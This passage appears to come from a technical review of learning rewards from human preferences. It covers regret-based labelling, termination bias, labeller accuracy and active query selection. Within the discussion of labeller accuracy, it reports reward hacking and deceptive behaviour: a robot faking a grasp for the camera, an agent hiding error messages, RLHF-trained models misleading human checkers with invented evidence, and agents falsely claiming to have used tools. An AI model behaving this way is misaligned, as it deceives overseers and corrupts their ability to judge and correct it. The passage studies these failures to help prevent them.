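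The rate of random mistakes can show how much better one outcome is than another, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

Partial return also fails when a segment is a single step, as in chat training, where a whole answer counts as one action. Labellers' preferences between single steps cannot reveal how much they value later rewards relative to immediate ones, which often affects which policy is best. The remaining failure occurs in tasks that can end at different times, and it matters most for agents.

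All of this describes ideal labellers, so although it is a reason to want people to judge by regret, it is not evidence that they do.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, what has the usual method been learning all these years? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give an answer that follows almost directly from the formulas. The usual method looks for a number for each step such that the sums predict people's choices. If choices depend on regret, the numbers that fit best are those whose sum is minus the regret. Each is the *advantage* of an action:

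$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An advantage is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse. In the vehicle example, every step has a true reward of −1, but a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The "reward model" has learned these advantages, and reinforcement learning then uses them as rewards.

This mistake is fairly harmless if the advantages are accurate. The highest possible sum of advantages from any situation is zero, and the vehicle reaches it only by taking a best action at every step. Maximizing that sum therefore gives the same best policies as maximizing the true reward. It is also easier. With the true reward, the vehicle has to learn that a step towards the goal leads to more reward later, whereas the advantage of that step already includes this benefit. Knox and colleagues found that in 100 small grid worlds, a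 standard learning algorithm needed less practice with advantages learned from simulated preferences than with the true reward.

This may help explain why the usual method has worked so well with human labellers. It doesn't explain every success, because the simulated labeller in the 2017 robot experiments did compare partial returns.

Treating advantages as rewards has two drawbacks. It adds an unnecessary reinforcement learning stage, since an agent could just take the action with the highest advantage. Advantages also depend on how the environment works. If a corridor becomes blocked, a reward of minus one per step is still correct, but the old advantage of entering the corridor is wrong.

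Knox and colleagues reinterpret chat training in the same way. Developers train a chat model to choose the answer that scores highest now, without adding up the scores of later answers in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good answer at one turn might lead the conversation somewhere unhelpful. But it is correct if the score is an advantage, because a labeller who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. Both interpretations lead to the same code, so the success of chat training can't show which is correct. The choice between them matters once a developer adds up scores over many turns.

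### When a constant decides how long a task should last

If one attempt at a task takes 10 steps and earns a total reward of 5, and another takes 30 steps and earns 4, the shorter attempt is better. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 6 and 7, which makes the longer attempt better. Adding any constant above 0.05 per step reverses the order.

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect such a constant, so they leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined. A reward model can therefore fit every answer perfectly and still be wrong about whether the agent should finish. In the vehicle example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves every such comparison the same, but the vehicle then earns the most reward by never reaching its goal.

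The constant does no harm if every attempt lasts equally long. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks avoided the problem because they had no early endings. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers commonly give all attempts a fixed length partly because partial return works badly otherwise. Rescaling the reward model's outputs to an average of zero doesn't solve the problem, because typical behaviour then scores zero whether or not carrying on is better than stopping.

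To see how often the problem changes behaviour, Knox and colleagues simulated labellers who judged by regret in 90 small grid worlds. Across 1,080 runs, they varied the number of preferences, the length of the segments and whether the labellers made mistakes. In each run, one agent took the action with the highest learned score in each situation, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. Another agent treated the scores as rewards and maximized their sum.

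The researchers had predicted which agent would do better from the total scores along loops, which are routes that return to their starting point. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that maximizes the sum will never finish, because it can go round that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will head for an ending. The predictions were correct in 73 of the 75 runs where the results differed. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

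The mistake made no difference in 93% of runs, and sometimes the bias helped, because finishing (or not finishing) happened to be the right thing to do. But the direction of the bias is close to arbitrary, and a developer who looks only at how well the reward model predicts preferences won't know whether it favours finishing or not finishing.

One remedy is to keep counting steps after a task ends, with a reward of zero for each extra step. A three-step segment can then contain one step of work and two of waiting, while the other segment contains three steps of work. A constant added to each working step no longer cancels when the two segments are compared. In 30 grid worlds, including such segments moved the best score in each situation closer to zero, the value it would have if the scores were true advantages, though not all the way. The equivalent for a language agent would be to compare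 a run that stopped at step 40 with one that continued to step 60.

A reward model that gives a whole agent log a single score has no per-step constant to add up. The constant becomes a danger when developers score steps separately, which the last section gave good reasons for doing. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematical reasoning, using a second model to score each step of a solution for correctness. When they added up the scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. Steps about how to approach the problem scored well, so the model learned to produce those without solving the problem. Training also collapsed towards answers with one step or none.

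To fix this, they judged each solution by its worst step, so that extra steps could not raise the total score. With this change, training on step scores matched the performance of training on verifiable rewards with about 30% as many training steps.

Averaging also has problems. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model rewarded partly for its average step score split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of correct steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step and got full marks.

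These experiments show that language models readily change the number of steps they take when the scoring rewards it. They don't measure termination bias in agents trained on preferences, because the model wrote one solution at a time and the step scores came from judgements of correctness instead of comparisons.

### Training a policy on regret directly

If comparisons reveal advantages, a developer could skip the reward model and learn the policy from them. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, worked out how. They use a version of reinforcement learning that values varied actions as well as reward. In this version, the advantage of an action is a constant $\alpha$ times the log of the probability that the best policy gives it:

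$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy (leaving out the discount on later steps):

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \sum_{\text{preferred}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\text{rejected}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right)$$

Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones. The arbitrary constant disappears because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation must sum to one. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same situation.

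Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks with segments of 64 steps. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's exact state. When the policy worked from images, the method did about as well as learning a reward first, with less than a quarter of the parameters and about 60% of the training time. The labels came from a simulated expert who judged by regret, so these results show how well the method works when its assumption is true.

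Results with human preferences were mixed. On one set of hopping data with 100 preferences, the method scored 109, against 89 for learning a reward first. On a set of walking data with 500 preferences, it scored 48, against 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels didn't reflect regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

At the time, they knew of no preference dataset for language models that covered several steps. Two later projects bring the idea closer to language agents. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to write short programs and web pages with a user over as many as ten rounds. The agents also had to ask for details missing from the first request. A second model learned the advantage of each message from Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole conversations. During training it had access to the correct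 solution, which made it easier to tell which questions had been useful. Success and win rates were about six percentage points higher than with other multi-turn training methods.

This is good evidence that comparisons of whole conversations can teach a model the advantage of each turn. It doesn't show anything about how people judge, because a language model played the user and automatic scores of the finished work determined the reward.

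*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapts regret to single answers. DPO ignores which model wrote the texts in a comparison. The paper's method, RePO, adds a term for how far the model that wrote the text tends to stray from the best policy over the rest of the answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RePO won 55% of comparisons on one chat benchmark after a correction for answer length, and DPO won 33%. But KTO, which assumes people weigh losses more heavily than gains, won 52% and beat RePO on another benchmark. RePO's better results than DPO are therefore weak evidence that labellers judge by regret. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research on how people imagine alternatives, but they didn't test whether their own labels reflect this, and they didn't train any agents.

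### Asking people to judge differently

Another way to close the gap is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery game and tried to steer participants towards judging routes by either partial return or regret. They displayed the relevant score beside each route, taught people to calculate it, or just reworded the question. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the intended rule, first for an unsteered group and then for the steered one.

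| Change | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule, then use the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then use a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, but it is impractical because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching also worked. Rewording the question as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" helped for partial return, but rewording it as "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret barely changed the answers. Apart from the experiment with displayed scores, each group had only nine or ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

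In every row, answers from the groups without steering agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which supports the earlier finding.

Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship instead of a van and different rewards. The researchers blame fatigue. Regret is harder to calculate than partial return, and people trained to use it reported more trouble concentrating, though they agreed with their rule more than the partial-return group agreed with theirs. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already followed regret 73% of the time. It may be better to let people judge decisions by intuition than to teach them to calculate regret.

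Answers that follow a rule more closely don't always produce a better reward model. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely than untrained people did, but in the original game their answers produced worse reward models. The likely cause is the constant from the previous section, since few of the randomly chosen pairs showed one van finishing while the other kept driving. Adding 50 such pairs with simulated answers improved the results.

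One experiment introduced luck through tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. When the question didn't steer people towards either measure, 67.8% of answers agreed with change in expected return and 65.9% with regret. These figures are too close to tell whether people were judging the outcomes or the quality of the decisions. When people were asked about decision-making, agreement with regret was lower, at 61.2%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

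Suppose one language agent deletes a folder without checking what is in it, and happens to lose nothing important. Another agent checks first but fails to finish because a website it needs goes down. A labeller who judges decisions will prefer the second run, but one who judges outcomes will prefer the first, and training on that preference will make careless deletion more likely.

None of these studies had people compare runs like these. The human evidence for regret comes mostly from small grid games, and Knox is an author of all the main papers behind it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn interactions in training. It would not be hard to run an experiment that shows people pairs of agent logs in which the careful run was unlucky and the careless run was lucky, and varies the question they are asked.

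For now, a developer could ask labellers which run in each pair had the better result and in which run the agent made better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they contain different information. A developer can learn from judgements of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

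## Can labellers judge what they are shown?

Labellers can judge results and decisions only if they can tell what happened. They usually could with short robot clips, and their answers were nearly as useful as those of a program that never made a mistake. The best-known failure came from a misleading camera angle. The record of a language agent's work hides much more than a camera does, and both people and AI judges make many mistakes when reading such records.

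### How good the robot labels were

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that, on most of their simulated robots, a human answer was at least half as useful for training as a simulated one. The result was similar on Atari games, where 5,500 human answers often trained a policy about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest human answers were less useful because people made errors, contractors working on the same game judged differently, and labels arrived at an uneven pace, which bunched them around a few kinds of situation. Only the first two are problems of judgement. In Enduro, a racing game, though, human answers worked better than the game's own score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

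The team also removed the penalty for driving the motors too hard from the robot tasks' standard rewards, because nobody can see motor force in a video. This made the comparison fairer to people, but it means the results apply only to goals that a viewer can see.

### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Human labelling is too slow for testing every new algorithm, so robotics researchers often use simulated labellers. A perfect one makes the problem look too easy. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore designed several imperfect ones. They start from this formula, where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps:

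$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(1)} - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(2)} \right] \right)$$

A higher $\beta$ makes the answers more consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to early steps. Each labeller differs from the perfect one in a single way:

| Labeller | Assumption about people | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | They always choose the segment with more reward | $\beta$ infinite, $\gamma = 1$ |
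| Stochastic | They make more errors when the segments are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | They slip equally often on easy and hard choices | 10% of answers reversed |
| Myopic | They mostly remember the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skip | They won't answer if neither segment is good enough | Minimum total reward |
| Equal | They call a tie if the segments are close | Minimum gap in reward |

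When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a step 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the last step. The Mistake labeller gets 10% of answers wrong, twice the error rate that the 2017 method allows for on obvious questions.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, which never choose the worse segment. They often did poorly with the Stochastic and Mistake labellers (a later section explains how wrong labels distort a reward model). On a task with a four-legged robot, the algorithms learned more from the Skip and Equal labellers than from the Oracle, so it can help to let labellers decline a question or call a tie.

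All six labellers calculate their answers from the true reward. They can give a wrong answer, but they always have full information about what happened, which real labellers often lack.

### A grasp that only looked like one

OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the same project, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

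The people who preferred those clips may have been paying full attention. In flat video, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. If two situations look the same, labellers will rate them equally, and training will favour whichever is easier to reach, which here is hovering rather than grasping. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the reward model's high score for hovering.

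OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the false grasp and could see what information was missing.

### When the labeller sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of this problem. Their labeller sees an observation $o(s)$ of a trajectory $s$, such as a log with some messages missing. Several trajectories could have produced that log, and the labeller has a belief $B$ about how likely each one is. The labeller's estimate of the total reward is an average over these possibilities, where $G$ is the true total:

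$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

The labeller then compares two logs using these estimates in the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard training and DPO both treat the answers as comparisons of $G$, so they learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ and favour the policy whose logs look best.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software by typing commands. It can add a few characters to a command to discard any error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the agent either never tried it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

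Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, no attempt is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −5. Hiding errors subtracts another point, because the user may need those messages. The installation works half the time. The labeller believes success messages, and thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean no attempt or a failed installation with hidden errors. The labeller therefore values an empty log at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

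| What the agent does | True average | How it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Hiding errors is the worst option, but it looks best to this labeller, even though the labeller is already quite suspicious. It would stop looking best only if the labeller were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant hidden errors.

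Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, when a policy looks better than the truly best policy because the labeller overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The opposite problem, *overjustification*, occurs when an agent gives up some true reward to stop the labeller from underestimating how well it did. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour with an adviser going over last week's work, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next steps. An agent might fill its log with unnecessary detail if labellers assume that anything missing from the log didn't happen.

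The paper proves that at least one of these problems must occur if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one has a higher apparent score and a lower true score, so its apparent score minus its true score must be larger. This means the labeller must overestimate the best-looking policy more, or underestimate it less, than the truly best one.

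Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what labellers see and believe. In four small tests, standard training led to the wrong action every time. Training that used the simulated labeller's exact beliefs led to the right action in three, though Lang and colleagues put one of those down to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the labeller's beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden any errors, so no number of comparisons between logs can show how much the labeller would value each case.

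### Testing people before and after training

Later in 2024, an experiment with real people found a similar effect in language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check the work of two models before and after reinforcement learning. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers and had thorough tests for the programs, so they could tell when people were wrong.

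The researchers recruited 35 people to check answers to the questions and 10 students with Python experience to check the programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The checkers had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own test cases. For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two different reward models, one trained on the preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.

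| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

Training hardly made the models' work more correct, but people approved of it more often. In the second row, people judged wrongly more often than they would have by guessing. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the checkers wrote.

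The result for programs is the weakest of the three, because no human preferences went into that reward. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. It isn't surprising that the model then produced programs that passed only easy tests. The reward models for the questions did learn from people, and those who labelled the training data for the second one had no time limit, so rushed labels were not the only cause of the problem.

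However, the checkers had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take a typical reader around 15 minutes to read properly. Someone labelling a long agent log is in much the same position. But the experiment used small models writing single answers, so it doesn't measure how often people misjudge agents, and the figures may be quite different for current models.

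### How well AI judges read agent records

Researchers have started to test how well AI models judge agents. AgentRewardBench (Xing Han Lù and colleagues, 2025) tests automatic judges on complete records of agents using websites. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which is closer to preference learning because the judge chooses the better of two records.

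Plan-RewardBench contains 1,171 pairs of agent records, one better and one worse. Both agents in a pair have the same request and tools. The pairs cover refusing unsafe requests, recovering from errors, planning, and recognising when the available tools can't help. Some of the worse records are real failed or weaker attempts. The researchers made others by introducing an error, such as a forgotten budget limit, into a good record, while trying to keep the length and style similar.

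A panel of AI models scored each record to determine the correct answers, and the researchers discarded cases that remained unclear. Two people then compared the records in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. People following detailed written criteria can therefore agree fairly well about short agent records, at least after the least clear cases are removed. These kappa values don't show how often the two people agreed with the AI panel.

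The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the correct record 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 scored 85% on refusals but only 46% on the hardest planning tasks, which involved several rounds with the user. Newer models may well do better. Some of the mistakes would be harmful in training. For example, judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered the question, so an agent trained on their choices could learn to make unnecessary calls too.

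Length made judging harder, but the pattern is less simple than it first appears. Accuracy was fairly stable when the text was under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that read both records together suffered most. Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture:

| Turns in the record | AI judges that compare both records | Reward models that score one at a time |
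|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The shortest records were among the hardest to judge, partly because length varies by task. Most of the very short records test whether an agent recognises that its tools are no use, which many judges find difficult to assess. The average record has fewer than 11 turns and the longest has 64, so the benchmark provides little evidence about runs of several hundred steps.

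A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt tool-calling tasks four times and used different judges to pick the best attempt. The agent scored 48.7 without a judge and 55.1 with Qwen-Plus as the judge. A judge that always found a successful attempt when there was one would have raised the score to 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half the possible gain. But choosing among four finished attempts does little to exploit a judge's weaknesses, whereas reinforcement learning exploits them much more because it keeps changing the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly.

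Another check found higher agreement between an AI judge and people. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent partly on the verdicts of a large Qwen3 model and compared that model's verdicts with human labels on 100 records. The verdicts matched the labels 89% of the time on whether the agent had completed everything the user asked for, 83% on whether the tool results supported the claims in its answer, and 81% on whether those results contained enough evidence for the task.

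These figures aren't directly comparable with the 70% on Plan-RewardBench. This judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on one record at a time, and nobody had chosen the records to be hard to tell apart. The training runs were also short, with a limit of 15 turns. Simple agreement can also overstate how well a judge performs. If people judged 80% of the answers to be faithful to the tool results, a judge that always said yes would agree with them 80% of the time.

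### When the agent writes the summary

A labeller who doesn't have half an hour to read a log will often read the agent's closing message instead. In the false grasp, the robot's position affected what the camera showed, but the camera still recorded the scene, whereas an agent that writes a closing message chooses what the labeller learns about its work. Lang and colleagues mention this problem but leave it out of their analysis. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing when they aren't.

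OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important, as Lang and colleagues note. In the Plan-RewardBench cases where the available tools could not help, the most common fault in the worse records was a false claim to have used a tool, though the researchers planted some of these claims. A labeller who read only the agent's closing message would rate such work too highly, and training on those ratings would reward similar messages.

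The limited view therefore affects both robots and language agents, and it is worse for agents. Cheap labels like those of 2017, which untrained contractors gave in seconds for less than one US cent each at the minimum wage, are also much harder to get. Wen and colleagues paid up to nine dollars per verdict on a short program to people who knew the programming language and had ten minutes to check it. Even before reinforcement learning, 31% of those verdicts were wrong.

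Developers may be able to improve the labeller's view, as the white lines did with the robot hand. They could show each claim in the closing message beside the tool output that supports it, and mark any claim that has none. Yue and colleagues did something similar for their AI judge, which saw the tool results along with the answer. An answer with unsupported claims could not earn a positive score. A labeller could check a page of claims much faster than a 200-step log, but would still not learn about an obstacle that the agent never mentioned.

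## How does a robot choose which comparisons to ask for?

The choice of comparisons matters more when each answer takes a skilled person minutes instead of seconds. Roboticists have long worked on this problem, which they call *active learning*. A program scores many possible queries by how much it would learn from the answers, then shows the labeller the highest-scoring ones. The most useful queries have answers that the program can't predict but the labeller can give easily. Finding them requires a good estimate of what is still uncertain about the reward, which most language reward models don't provide.

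### A belief instead of a single best guess

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, kept track of all the rewards that a person teaching their simulated car might have in mind. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the method in full. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features:

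$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

For the car, the features $\phi$ are its distance from the nearest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. Researchers choose these by hand, so the program only has to learn the weights $w$. It keeps a *belief*, which gives a probability to every possible set of weights. Each set predicts the labeller's choice through the Bradley–Terry model, and each answer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

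$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b(w)\, P(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

Suppose there are only two possible sets of weights, one for a cautious driver and one for a hurried driver, and they are equally likely. The first clip shows a car keeping its distance, and the second shows it squeezing past at speed. A labeller would prefer the first clip with 90% probability under the cautious weights and 10% under the hurried weights. If the labeller picks the first clip, we multiply each set's starting probability by the probability of that answer, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the cautious weights and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the hurried weights. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 90% and 10%. A second answer like this would raise the probability of the cautious weights to about 99%.

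A real belief covers infinitely many sets of weights, so the program works with a sample of 1,000, in which more likely sets appear more often. The spread of the sample shows how much is still unknown. In Bıyık and Sadigh's study, ten people each answered 150 queries about the car, and two had unusual views on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second dismissed some collisions as near misses. The program's belief stayed more spread out for these two than for everyone else.

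### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose the query that would remove the most *volume* from the belief. In the example, the probabilities added up to 1 before the answer and to 0.5 before rescaling, so the answer removed half the volume. The program doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it scores each query by the smaller of the two possible removals:

$$\text{score} = \min\big\{\, 1 - \bar P(1 \succ 2),\;\; 1 - \bar P(2 \succ 1) \,\big\}$$

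Here $\bar P$ is the predicted chance of each answer, averaged over the belief. A query gets the highest possible score, 0.5, when the average prediction is 50%. Such a query is like the best question in a guessing game, which splits the remaining possibilities in half.

But the average can be 50% either because half the hypotheses firmly predict one answer and half the other, or because every hypothesis gives each answer a 50% chance. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a query showing the same clip twice, which is the second case, gets the highest possible score. Any answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, so half the volume disappears, but rescaling then restores the original belief.

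Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best query usually stopped at one that was better than similar queries but not the best overall, and such queries tend to be more informative than comparing a clip with itself. A more powerful search could therefore have made the questions worse. A proof also showed that choosing queries one at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best possible plan, but this doesn't guarantee informative questions, because a useless query removes as much volume as any other.

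### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* recommends choosing queries by *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. For a query with two options, it is

$$\text{gain} = h\big(\bar P\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[\, h(P_w) \,\big], \qquad h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$P_w$ is the chance of preferring the first option under one set of weights, and $h$ measures how unpredictable an answer is in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the labeller will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the labeller's weights, because the labeller finds the choice hard. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves only the uncertainty that an answer can resolve.

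The table compares three queries, again with two equally likely hypotheses.

| Query | First hypothesis predicts | Second hypothesis predicts | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Murky pair | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| Clear pair | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so volume removal scores every query the same and the first term of the information gain is always 1 bit. The second term is 1 bit for the identical clips, 0.97 bits for the murky pair and 0.47 bits for the clear pair. A labeller would have to answer at least 19 murky queries to give the program as much information as one clear query.

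A good query therefore has to be easy to answer, whichever hypothesis is true. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would cut the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a question about 3 and 7 would divide the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

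Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants answer queries about two simulated tasks and 12 answer queries about a real robot arm. For each task, each person saw 15 queries from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported less often that they couldn't tell the clips apart.

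The paper adds an "about equal" button, with a setting for the smallest difference a person can perceive. In the simulations, two equally good clips had a 46% chance of getting that answer. The paper also adds a rule for when to stop asking. Each query has a penalty, and the program stops once no remaining query has an information gain greater than its penalty. The rule relies on answers becoming less informative, on average, as the program learns more.

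The time a comparison takes matters much more for language agents, because reading times vary so widely. Suppose a developer asks for a comparison only if it should provide at least 0.01 bits of information per minute of a labeller's time. Comparing two full logs takes an hour, so it would have to provide 0.6 bits, and even a query as clear as the one in the table provides less. Comparing two fifteen-step continuations takes about fourteen and a half minutes, including the time to understand the situation, so it would have to provide only about 0.15 bits.

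Information gain has less theoretical support than it first seemed to. *Asking Easy Questions* offers a proof that picking the best query at each step does nearly as well as the best possible sequence of queries. But *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which several of the same researchers acknowledge that no such guarantee is known.

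### Disagreement between reward models

A reward model that is a neural network has far too many weights for the sampling method that Sadigh and colleagues used. Christiano and colleagues replaced the belief with their three reward models. For every pair of clips they planned to show, they drew about ten candidate pairs. Each model predicted the labeller's choice, and the system showed the pairs on which the predictions varied most:

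$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \big(P_k - \bar P\big)^2$$

If two models replace the two hypotheses in the table, their disagreement is 0 for the identical clips, 0.01 for the murky pair and 0.16 for the clear pair. Information gain ranks them in the same order, so disagreement avoids the worst failure of volume removal.

Disagreement and information gain can rank comparisons differently, though. If one model predicts 99% and the other 79%, their disagreement is 0.01, the same as for the murky pair. But the information gain is 0.09 bits, three times as high, because the labeller's answer would be less random. Disagreement measures only how far apart the predictions are and doesn't subtract the labeller's own uncertainty.

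Three models are also a very small sample. They share a design and most of their training data, so their predictions can easily agree and all be wrong. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing comparisons at random. They would have preferred to estimate the value of the information in each answer, but left that to future work. The next section covers how many labels such rules save.

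### Choosing several queries at once

The early methods were slow. Sadigh and colleagues' program built each query from scratch by searching over every possible movement of the car, and it had to update its estimate of the labeller's preferences before starting on the next. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests on five simulated tasks, this method took 79 to 189 seconds per query, while the labeller waited.

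Bıyık and Sadigh instead generated 500,000 pairs of random trajectories in advance and picked ten queries at a time. This cut the wait to between four and six seconds per query and would allow several people to label at once. The drawback is that the program chooses all ten before seeing any answers. If it takes the ten with the highest scores, many will be nearly identical, so once one is answered, the others will add almost no information.

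Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, solved this with a *determinantal point process*, a mathematical tool for choosing varied sets. Each query $i$ has an information gain $q_i$, and each pair of queries has a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which depends on how close the differences between their clips' features are. For a batch of two, the score is

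$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, \big(1 - S_{12}^2\big)$$

If the two queries are identical, $S_{12}$ is 1 and the score is zero. Suppose the program has already chosen a query with a gain of 0.5 bits. Adding a second query with the same gain and a similarity of 0.95 to the first would give a score of 0.006. Adding one with a gain of only 0.3 bits but a similarity of 0.2 would give 0.022, so the less informative query is the better addition.

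For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$, which grows as the queries become more informative and less alike. There are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten queries from the 200 most informative, too many to check, so the program builds the batch one query at a time, adding whichever raises the score most. The average wait in these experiments was about three seconds per query. In simulations, the program learned faster from batches chosen this way than from those chosen by five other batch methods on four of five tasks.

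Batches still lose some information, because the robot chooses the last query in a batch before it sees the answer to the first. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and using larger ones later, since early answers change the robot's belief most.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

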